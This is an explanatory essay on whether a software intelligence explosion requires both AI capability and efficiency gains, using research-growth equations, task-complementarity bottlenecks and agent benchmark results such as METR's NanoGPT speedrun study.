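# Whether a Software Intelligence Explosion Needs Gains in Both AI Capability and AI Efficiency

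## What a software intelligence explosion is and how research progress is modelled

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that sustains itself through better software alone, without more computer chips or human researchers. AI systems would help with AI research, which would produce better AI systems that could help more. Researchers disagree about whether this loop would keep accelerating or slow down, partly because they disagree about which kinds of improvement it needs. AI software can improve by becoming able to do research tasks that only people could do before, or by getting more work out of each chip on tasks it already handles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an explosion needs both kinds of gain in the long run, and that extra progress in one cannot make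 up for too little in the other. It is unclear from the historical data whether both kinds of gain are fast enough.

### What counts as an explosion

The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per unit of time, so something that goes from 100 to 110 in a year grows at 10% a year. A denotes the technology level, a single index of how advanced AI software is. Tadepalli counts a process as a software intelligence explosion if, with chips and researchers fixed, the growth rate of A eventually rises by at least some fixed percentage for every 1% gain in A, however high A goes. A temporary rise in the growth rate does not qualify, nor does a shift to a faster but constant rate.

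A one-off speed-up in research is not an explosion. Suppose a coding assistant doubles the output of every AI researcher and then improves no further. Progress speeds up once, then slows again as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

Fully automating research is different from making its progress accelerate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate "R&D automatability", the point at which AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at equal cost, from "self-sustaining acceleration". Even in a laboratory without any people, new ideas could get harder to find faster than the artificial workforce grows. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration does not require full automation either. People keep some share of the tasks at every technology level, and whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly that share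 shrinks. Partial automation is already far along. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic that AI systems wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. They still judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

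The word "software" excludes growth that comes from more or better chips. AI could also speed up chip design and manufacture, but those gains would take years because they require building factories, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. Holding chips fixed makes the definition clear but hard to study empirically. Chips and research staff both grew quickly during recent AI progress, so the speed of that progress does not show how fast AI would improve through software alone.

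### Good's argument

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument leaves out how much work each further improvement takes. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as the one before it, but each improvement takes four times as much work as the last. Each generation then takes twice as long to arrive as the previous one, so the machines keep improving without end but there is no explosion. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good: if ideas become harder to find, or if some step in the loop hits a bottleneck, the explosion may not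 follow. Whether it does depends on how quickly research speeds up compared with how quickly the work per improvement grows, and comparing the two requires a model.

### The standard equation

Economists describe such comparisons with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with other inputs fixed. When output is proportional to a power of an input, the exponent is the elasticity. For example, if output is proportional to the square root of an input, the exponent is 0.5, so a 1% rise in the input raises output by about 0.5%, and doubling output requires quadrupling the input.

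The equation that most of this literature uses comes from the study of whole economies. In earlier growth models, the growth rate of knowledge depended on the number of researchers, so a growing research workforce should have made growth accelerate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model. With Tadepalli's symbols, its central equation is:

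dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is how much the technology level, A, rises per unit of time. A has no natural unit, so people who apply the equation use a proxy, such as how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard.

R is research output. It originally stood for the number of researchers, but here it covers whatever people and AI systems produce together. The constant δ converts research into progress. It sets the timescale but doesn't affect whether growth speeds up or slows down.

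The exponent λ is the duplication parameter. If λ is one, twice the research effort brings twice the progress. If it is below one, twice the effort brings less than twice the progress, because people working in parallel partly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its progress.

The remaining factor, A^(1−β), is the effect of existing knowledge on the rate of new discoveries. In a later survey, *Growth and Ideas*, Jones explains that past discoveries make today's researchers more effective, but that the obvious ideas are found first. He compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. The exponent combines these two opposing effects, with β measuring idea difficulty. At β = 0, progress would be proportional to A, and a constant workforce would keep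 A growing at a constant percentage rate. At β = 1, the two effects cancel, so the same effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and the percentage growth rate falls. When β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

For most fields, the evidence points to a β well above zero. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) examined industries, products and firms and found that research effort was rising substantially while output per researcher fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli points out that a laboratory can learn only once to remove duplicated text from its training data, or to correct the balance between a model's size and the amount of data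 it learns from.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed workforce, everything on the right side of the equation is constant except A^(−β), which falls as A rises. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. For growth to stay steady, R has to keep growing, and A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. That ratio is the "returns to research", usually written r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, explain that if doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, the returns are one, and if it quadruples efficiency, they are two.

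### When AI supplies the researchers

Now let AI systems do the research. Suppose A measures how many automated researchers a given stock of chips can run. If A doubles, the same chips run twice as many, so R is proportional to A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this move back to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to Hans Moravec. Putting a multiple of A in place of R gives:

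growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, the exponent is positive and every gain in A raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller than β, growth slows, and if the two are equal, so that r = 1, growth stays exponential. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses r > 1 as the test for an explosion, on the premise that AI already does all AI research. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity but also exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating outcome "foom" and the decelerating one "fizzle", terms it takes from Ajeya Cotra.

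Chan and colleagues work through a case with r above 1, where λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. In an invented case with r below 1, where λ = 0.7 and β = 1, r is 0.7. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, and takes 23% longer than the one before. The table compares both cases with a fixed workforce with β = 1, starting from the same first doubling.

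| Case | First four doublings of A (months) | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workforce, β = 1 | 4.5, 9, 18, 36 | about 192 years |
| AI workforce, r = 0.7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6.8, 8.4 | about 9 years |
| AI workforce, r = 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 | about 17 months |

Below the line, growth slows throughout, but the feedback still makes an enormous difference to how far AI gets in a decade. Above the line, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings as at the start. The inputs to that case are somewhat doubtful, however, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort more than doubles progress. This is the opposite of the effect of duplicated work, and Tadepalli's model rules it out by assumption.

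If doublings continued forever as in the bottom row, each taking 76% as long as the last, they would all finish in about 19 months, and A would then be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The equation can fit well over a huge range of A and then fail when some limit takes effect. Ord also shows that reaching infinity in finite time is partly an artefact of using powers in the equation. If dA/dt were A log A instead, A would grow faster than any exponential but stay finite at every point in time. Authors differ on whether such growth counts as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, while Tadepalli requires only sustained acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, the two definitions cover the same cases.

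### What a single index leaves out

The step from A to R used one number for all research labour, so it treated having more researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Few people who have worked in a laboratory would believe this, and the same doubt applies to copies of a mediocre AI system.

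Chan and colleagues run into the difficulty when they justify making R proportional to A. If A measures how efficiently AI systems run, proportionality is natural, since halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of copies. If A measures capability, they have to assume that each gain is worth a proportional number of extra researchers, which they call "potentially questionable". They suspect this assumption undervalues capability gains, because a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

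Ord reaches a similar view through a different argument. A model in which A measures only efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion", which Ord treats as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. This assumes, as the model does, that AI can already do research as well as people can. If it can't, some tasks remain that no number of copies can perform, and the single index may overstate the acceleration.

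Tadepalli splits the index into capability and efficiency. Capability, in the model's narrow sense, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can already perform. For example, translation software that handles only French would gain capability by adding Finnish, and efficiency by translating twice as many French pages on the same machine.

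If the French translations simply get better, most people would call that a gain in capability, as Eth and Davidson do. Tadepalli counts it as a gain in efficiency, on the assumption that quality and cost are interchangeable within a task, so that doing a job outstandingly is equivalent to doing it adequately at a lower price. The problem of the students and Radford therefore remains within each task. Tadepalli concedes this and defends the assumption as easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. Under this assumption, an AI system with better judgement than any human about which experiments to run would count only as more efficient.

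### Three uses of computing power

Efficiency is output per unit of computing power, or "compute". AI developers use training compute to create models, experiment compute to test research ideas, often on small models they won't release, and inference compute to run existing models. When those models do research, the amount of inference compute determines how many automated researchers are at work.

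That workforce could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's. Doubling efficiency would double that number without any new chips.

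In Tadepalli's model, compute means only inference compute. The model describes when AI labour can replace human labour, but doesn't address whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training could stop an explosion first. The distinction between inference and training also complicates the evidence on r. Inference efficiency determines the number of automated researchers, but, as Chan and colleagues note, existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows how similar the returns on the two are.

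## Why efficiency gains alone run into human bottlenecks

Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researcher-equivalents for OpenAI's chips measures the amount of AI labour and assumes that AI can do all of the work. If AI can write the code for an experiment but can't judge which experiment is worth running, a more efficient model gives the laboratory more code, but the laboratory still depends on a fixed number of people for judgement. How much this slows research depends on how far more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another.

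### Research as a collection of tasks

Tadepalli treats AI research as a continuum of tasks numbered from 0 to 1. AI can perform the tasks numbered up to α, and only people can perform the rest, so at α = 0.5 AI can perform half of the tasks. What looks like a single activity can include tasks of both kinds. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

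The amount of work done on a task, r(i), is

r(i) = ℓ(i) + ν z(i), if AI can perform the task

r(i) = ℓ(i), if only people can

where ℓ(i) is the number of people on the task, z(i) is the inference compute on it, and ν is efficiency. The plus sign makes people and AI perfect substitutes on automatable tasks. If one unit of compute does the work of three people, three people can leave the task and nothing is lost. Multiplying the laboratory's whole stock of compute, Z, by ν gives its effective compute, X, which measures AI labour in researcher-equivalents and rises with efficiency.

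The tasks then combine into research output:

R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so the scarcest task determines output. Tadepalli assumes that research tasks are complements, meaning that σ is below one. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which also gives the average speed of a journey split into equal distances. A traveller who walks half the distance at 2 km/h will average less than 4 km/h, however fast they travel the other half.

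The laboratory assigns people and compute to get the most research out of them. Because the tasks are complements, extra work is worth most where the least has been done, so compute goes evenly across all the tasks that AI can perform. Where the people go depends on how much AI labour there is. Take 100 researchers, AI labour equal to another 20, and α = 0.5. If all the people stayed on human-only tasks, the automatable half would get too little work, so 40 of them join the AI there. Each half then gets 60 units of work, and research output is simply L + X, or 120, where L is the number of researchers. Once AI labour passes 100, every automatable task gets more work than any human-only task even without help, and all the people move to the tasks that only they can do. In general this happens when α is below X/(L + X), and research capacity, the most output that the laboratory can get, is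 then

R = [ α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The same three quantities apply to research outside AI: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity on them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) uses them for fields from cancer drugs to software design.

### The ceiling

When σ is below one, the exponent on X in this formula is negative. As X grows, the term that contains it shrinks towards zero, and only the term for human labour remains. Research capacity therefore approaches

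ceiling = L (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

and never exceeds it. No cleverer assignment of work gets around the limit, since the human-only tasks can't receive more than L people between them.

If σ = 0.5, α = 0.5, and the whole research staff counts as one unit (L = 1), the ceiling is 4, which is four times what the staff would produce without AI.

| AI labour, X | Research capacity | Gain from 1% more AI labour | Gain from 1% more people |
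|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.64 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 3.996 | 0.001% | 0.999% |

A hundredfold rise in AI labour, from 10 to 1,000, adds about 10% to research. Hiring 10% more people would do about as much.

The fourfold gain is still large, and it has two sources. AI frees people from half of the tasks, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work. The other half of the tasks also stops holding anything up, like the stretch of the journey that takes no time, and at σ = 0.5 this doubles output again. At a σ of zero only the first doubling would occur. The ceiling is therefore very sensitive to σ, and increasingly so as AI takes over more of the work:

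| Share of tasks open to AI | Ceiling at σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 100 million |

These are multiples of what the same people would produce alone. In the bottom right corner, the ceiling is so high that it might never limit a laboratory. In the top left, a few researcher-equivalents of AI labour per person already provide most of the possible gain.

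If α stays fixed, the ceiling rules out an explosion. Research output can't rise above a constant, so the growth equation reduces to the case of a larger but still fixed workforce. With λ = 1 and β = 1, a fourfold rise in research output makes the technology level A grow four times as fast at first. After A doubles twice, ideas are hard enough to find that the growth rate is back where it started, and it keeps falling.

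With a fixed number of people, the ceiling on research output rises only if the share of tasks that require humans shrinks. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, each halving of that share raises the ceiling fourfold. If the ceiling rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress can't keep accelerating, even with unlimited AI efficiency.

### The Baumol effect

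A version of this problem affects whole economies. In 1967 William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, such as many services, take up more of it. When food gets cheaper, for example, people don't eat much more of it, so their spending shifts to things that are still expensive. Aghion, Jones and Jones combined this observation with a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

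In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until almost everything is automated. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and the machines' output has become cheap. The table for the laboratory shows the same pattern. At X = 1,000, AI does half of the tasks and nearly all of the work by volume, yet almost all the value of an extra unit of input comes from people.

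Aghion and colleagues then applied the task model to the production of ideas instead of goods, and Tadepalli's model builds on that step. In their version, a one-off increase in the share of automated research tasks raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If instead a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so research effort per task grows exponentially. This sustains steady growth but not explosive growth. When tasks are complementary, the route they consider to explosive growth is full automation.

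*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the most detailed attempt to quantify such bottlenecks. They call the scarce tasks "weak links", and attribute most past productivity growth in American business to moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's reading of the historical record to date each task's automation, and it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of their preferred 0.3. But both figures suggest that improving machines on an unchanging list of tasks would have produced less than half of the growth.

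Jones and Tonetti also ask what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at everything that software does now. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, and at σ = 0.5 output would also rise by about 2%. Infinite productivity on cognitive tasks worth a third of the economy would raise output by about 18% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = 0.5, and more than threefold at σ = 0.75. These figures assume that everyone stays in their present job, so they omit the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks. They also cover the whole economy, which includes a lot of physical work. The same formula would give much bigger gains in AI research, where coding is a much larger share of the work.

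### Whether more agents can replace missing abilities

The ceiling follows from the assumptions of the task model. It is a separate matter whether real AI systems behave as if some of the work were beyond them, however many copies run. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a simple way to think about this. Possible improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower and can reach every apple. If p is the share of apples within the robot's reach, then

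apples remaining = p e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1−p) e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are spending on people and on AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. An agent here is an AI system that works through a long task on its own. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does nothing for the upper branches.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents find apples ten times as fast as people per dollar but can reach only 30% of them. After the first $1,000, an agent has picked 19% of the apples, and a person would have picked 10% for the same money. The person catches up at about $3,500. By $5,000 the person has 39% and the agent is stuck just below 30%. A second agent wouldn't help, because it would search the same empty branches, so Cunningham and Shetty hold that one agent can be worth one person while two agents are not worth two people. A laboratory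 would do best to spend on agents first, switch to people once the agents' returns fall to the human level, and return to agents when a new model can reach higher. Each generation of models then gives a one-time jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration.

The bottleneck in this model differs from the one in Tadepalli's task model. Here, each improvement is valuable on its own, so agents can make some without human help until they run out of ones they are able to make. In the task model, every further advance needs some human work. Evidence that agents run out of improvements therefore supports the broader claim that quantity can't always replace ability, but it doesn't measure σ.

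METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the prediction on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same speed-up. Below that budget, the agent would achieve a larger speed-up than the person for the same money.

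That requires an estimate of how much human labor progress takes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who estimated that they had spent roughly 140 hours on six records, for a combined improvement of 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the submitted code, then scaled up the results to match the interviews. The resulting estimate was about 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours were spent on ideas that failed. One contributor said the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

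METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to cover their running costs and experiments, and let them work for up to five days. They started from a record of about 86 seconds. Because training times vary from run to run, METR repeated each claimed improvement more than 40 times. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively. METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

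The agents' curves mostly had the predicted shape, with a quick early gain and then a long flat stretch, although the newer models kept finding small improvements after thousands of dollars of spending. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, largely by changing the settings of the same few quantities. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas acceptable and especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found. But the maintainer described the changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

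The dollar figures deserve little weight because they depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% speed-up costs people. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The flattening of the agents' own curves doesn't depend on this estimate, but it could partly reflect the set-up. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents used them wastefully, though it doubts that less waste would have raised the final speed-up much. The starting record also already included some improvements by AI, which would have left fewer easy ones. The study tested agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they would add to a person's work.

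Newer models do get further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's study left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the models METR tested. All three appear in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* from the AI company Prime Intellect, which compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Prime Intellect used a different track of the contest, where the aim is to reduce training steps, and scored each model by how much of the gap to the human record it closed. The one-day figures below are calculated from the published step counts.

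| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed at best | Running time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |

The one-day column suggests that better models raise the plateau, as the apple-picking model predicts. Fable 5's results fit less well with the idea of a fixed reach. It saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week or so, so the returns to extra AI labour fell sharply per day but didn't stop. None of the 18 models matched the human record. They were catching up with improvements that people had already found, some of which may have been in their training data. METR ran into this problem when it started agents from an older record. Adding AI labour seems to achieve more than a strict plateau implies, but much less than adding an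 equal number of human researchers would.

### Whether research tasks are complements

The ceiling exists only if σ is below one. At σ = 1, with half of the tasks open to AI as before, raising AI labour from 10 to 100 to 1,000 lifts research capacity from 6.3 to 20 to 63, with no upper limit. Aghion and colleagues find that an explosion is then possible without full automation, provided that AI and other machines take over enough of the tasks. If σ is above one, research no longer requires people, and in their model growth can explode even if the share of automated tasks never changes.

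If σ were slightly below one, there would again be a ceiling, but it would be too high to matter much. At σ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 1,024 times what people produce alone. A thousand researcher-equivalents of AI labour per person would raise the laboratory's output to only 33 times that level, leaving plenty of room for further efficiency gains. Over any finite stretch of progress, the difference between a σ of 0.5 and 0.9 may therefore matter more than the difference between 0.9 and 1.

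Nobody has directly estimated σ for the tasks in AI research, so the evidence comes from the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti start from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. They add that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. This is good evidence that tasks are complements in the economy as a whole, which includes physical work that software can't do, such as rewiring a house. But a research laboratory does most of its work on computers, so σ may be different there.

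There are reasons to expect good ideas and testing to be complements there too, since an idea produces nothing until someone tests it and testing bad ideas produces very little. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of research "taste" as one thing that could leave people as the bottleneck, so that each addition to inference compute would help less than the last. The NanoGPT runs also suggest this, at least for the models METR tested, because the agents had 32 processors and hundreds of attempts but mostly used them for fine adjustments.

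Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to this premise. Part of the gap, though, comes from disagreement about how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner. Someone can hold that view and still accept that tasks only humans can do will limit output for as long as they exist.

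A more difficult objection for the model is that its list of tasks is fixed. A laboratory short of people with good judgement has a strong incentive to reorganise its research to depend less on judgement. It could, for example, try every plausible idea at small scale and keep those that work, which replaces a hard decision with a lot of routine work that AI can do. Jones and Tonetti treat such changes as new procedures for old tasks, as when a tractor replaces a plough. They also note that capital replaces labour more easily once the set of automated tasks can change, so a ceiling calculated for today's way of working would be too low for a laboratory with time to adapt. In Tadepalli's terms, though, such a reorganisation raises α. It gets past the human bottleneck by moving work out of the human-only share, which extra efficiency on the old tasks would not do.

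## Why capability gains alone run into rival compute

When AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do before, a laboratory has to use its chips for those tasks. Suppose a laboratory divides its research into 100 tasks, of which AI can do 40, and has 1,000 chips for running AI, or 25 for each of those 40 tasks. If AI then learns ten more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same 1,000 chips over 50 tasks. Each task now gets 20 chips, so the original 40 tasks each lose a fifth of their computing power.

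Economists call a resource rival if using it for one purpose prevents using it for another. Computing power that goes into debugging code can't also go into planning experiments. A trained model is not rival, because any number of chips can run copies of it. Once a model can do a new task, so can every copy, but each copy still needs chips to run on.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that chips moved between uses in this way after the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments in August 2026. Over the following week, researchers assigned 59% fewer processors to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models and 17% more to other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop. These chips were running training and experiments, not automated researchers, but the episode shows that a laboratory's chips usually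 have other uses.

### The second ceiling

Spreading chips across more tasks helps at first, because each task AI takes over frees people for the tasks only they can do. The example laboratory again has AI labour equal to ten times its research staff (L = 1, X = 10) and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. The staff would supply one unit of work per task if they had to cover every task alone.

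| Share of tasks open to AI | AI work per automated task | Human work per human-only task | Research capacity | Gain from 1% more AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 0.09% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.19 | 0.35% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 9.62 | 0.62% |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0.91% |

Extra AI labour adds almost nothing in the top row, where people are the bottleneck, but it would provide most of the laboratory's potential gains in the bottom row. Higher capability has tripled research capacity, but it has also made chips the bottleneck instead of people.

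The total amount of work is the same in every row, at L + X = 11. Only its distribution changes. In the top row, half of the tasks get 20 units and half get 2. The ordinary average of those is 11, but the harmonic mean, which gives research output at σ = 0.5, is only 3.64. An uneven spread always produces less than an even one with the same total, so research output can't exceed what an even spread would give:

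R ≤ L + X

Tadepalli derives this limit alongside the human bottleneck. Unlike the human bottleneck, this limit doesn't depend on σ, which measures how well research tasks substitute for one another. A low σ increases the loss from an uneven spread, but an even spread yields L + X whatever σ is, so doubts about σ don't affect this half of the argument.

The spread becomes even when AI work per automated task, X/α, equals human work per human-only task, L/(1−α). Solving for α gives the saturation point:

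α* = X/(L + X)

In the example, this is 10/11, or about 91%. If AI learns more tasks than that, the laboratory gains nothing. Spreading AI labour over all of them would leave fewer than 11 units per task, so people go back to doing some of the work that AI could do. At α = 0.95, 45% of the staff would be doing such work. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow adoption may also lead a company to keep employing people on research that AI could do. A shortage of chips would have the same effect.

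Even full automation would leave capacity at 11. With efficiency fixed, the growth equation then gives

growth rate of A ≤ δ (L + X)^λ A^(−β)

so the limit on growth falls as the technology level rises, as it would with a larger but fixed human workforce. With λ = 1 and β = 1, an elevenfold rise in research output makes progress eleven times as fast at first. After about three and a half doublings of A, the growth rate is back to what the people alone would have achieved at the start.

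### Efficiency as population growth

Steady growth requires a rising number of researchers, so Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers. If each researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. A capability gain is more like retraining existing workers for a wider range of jobs, which makes them more useful without adding to their number.

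This population could grow much faster than a human one. Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, efficiency gains at today's pace would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

How much the extra workers add depends on how many tasks they can do. In the example, doubling efficiency when AI can do only half of the tasks raises research capacity from 3.64 to 3.81. Doubling it when AI can do 91% of them raises capacity from 11 to about 20. It also moves the saturation point up to 95%, so further capability gains become useful again.

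Models of whole economies don't usually have this problem. In the kind of model that Aghion and colleagues use, automation also spreads machines over more tasks, but it raises output, and the economy invests part of its output in new machines, so the dilution is temporary. In a software intelligence explosion, chips correspond to the machines, and their number is fixed by definition.

In practice, AI companies do buy more chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute, and they consider it obvious that this loop already operates within individual firms. The loop could keep raising the ceiling even if efficiency did not improve. But the acceleration would then depend on how fast factories can make chips, so it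 would no longer come from software alone.

### Moving chips into research

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still change what it uses them for. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported that the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI to write code for the company) had grown 100-fold in six months. The company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens, rose about 22-fold over the same period. OpenAI also reported that median use of the coding tool Codex in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

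Such shifts can increase AI labour without any gain in efficiency, but only until the share reaches 100%. A share that has grown 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July and could rise at most another tenfold. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, so it isn't clear how much further it can grow. The company also warns that these adoption measures don't by themselves measure research progress.

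The 100-fold figure describes a shift within research compute, which left less for other research uses such as experiments. A company could go further by taking chips from customers. In *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models and the rest to training and experiments. A company that already used all of that 44% for research could increase its AI labour only by a factor of 2.3 if it switched the rest to running models too.

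It could then try to take chips from other companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so acquiring all the world's AI compute would multiply the company's supply by seven to ten. Together, the two steps would raise AI labour roughly 15- to 23-fold, or about four doublings, but would leave the company with no customers and no chips for testing its ideas.

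Reallocation would become prohibitively expensive long before that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so moving any chip to research means turning away paying work. A large shift could speed up research considerably, but each shift raises the ceiling only once, while ideas keep getting harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 1, doubling research output allows only one more doubling of A before growth returns to its previous rate.

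### How large the AI workforce already is

The example assumed ten units of AI labour per unit of human labour. The real ratio could be so high that the ceiling hardly matters. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million researcher-equivalents for OpenAI, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because they equate one researcher's working day with anywhere from 50,000 to 5 million tokens.

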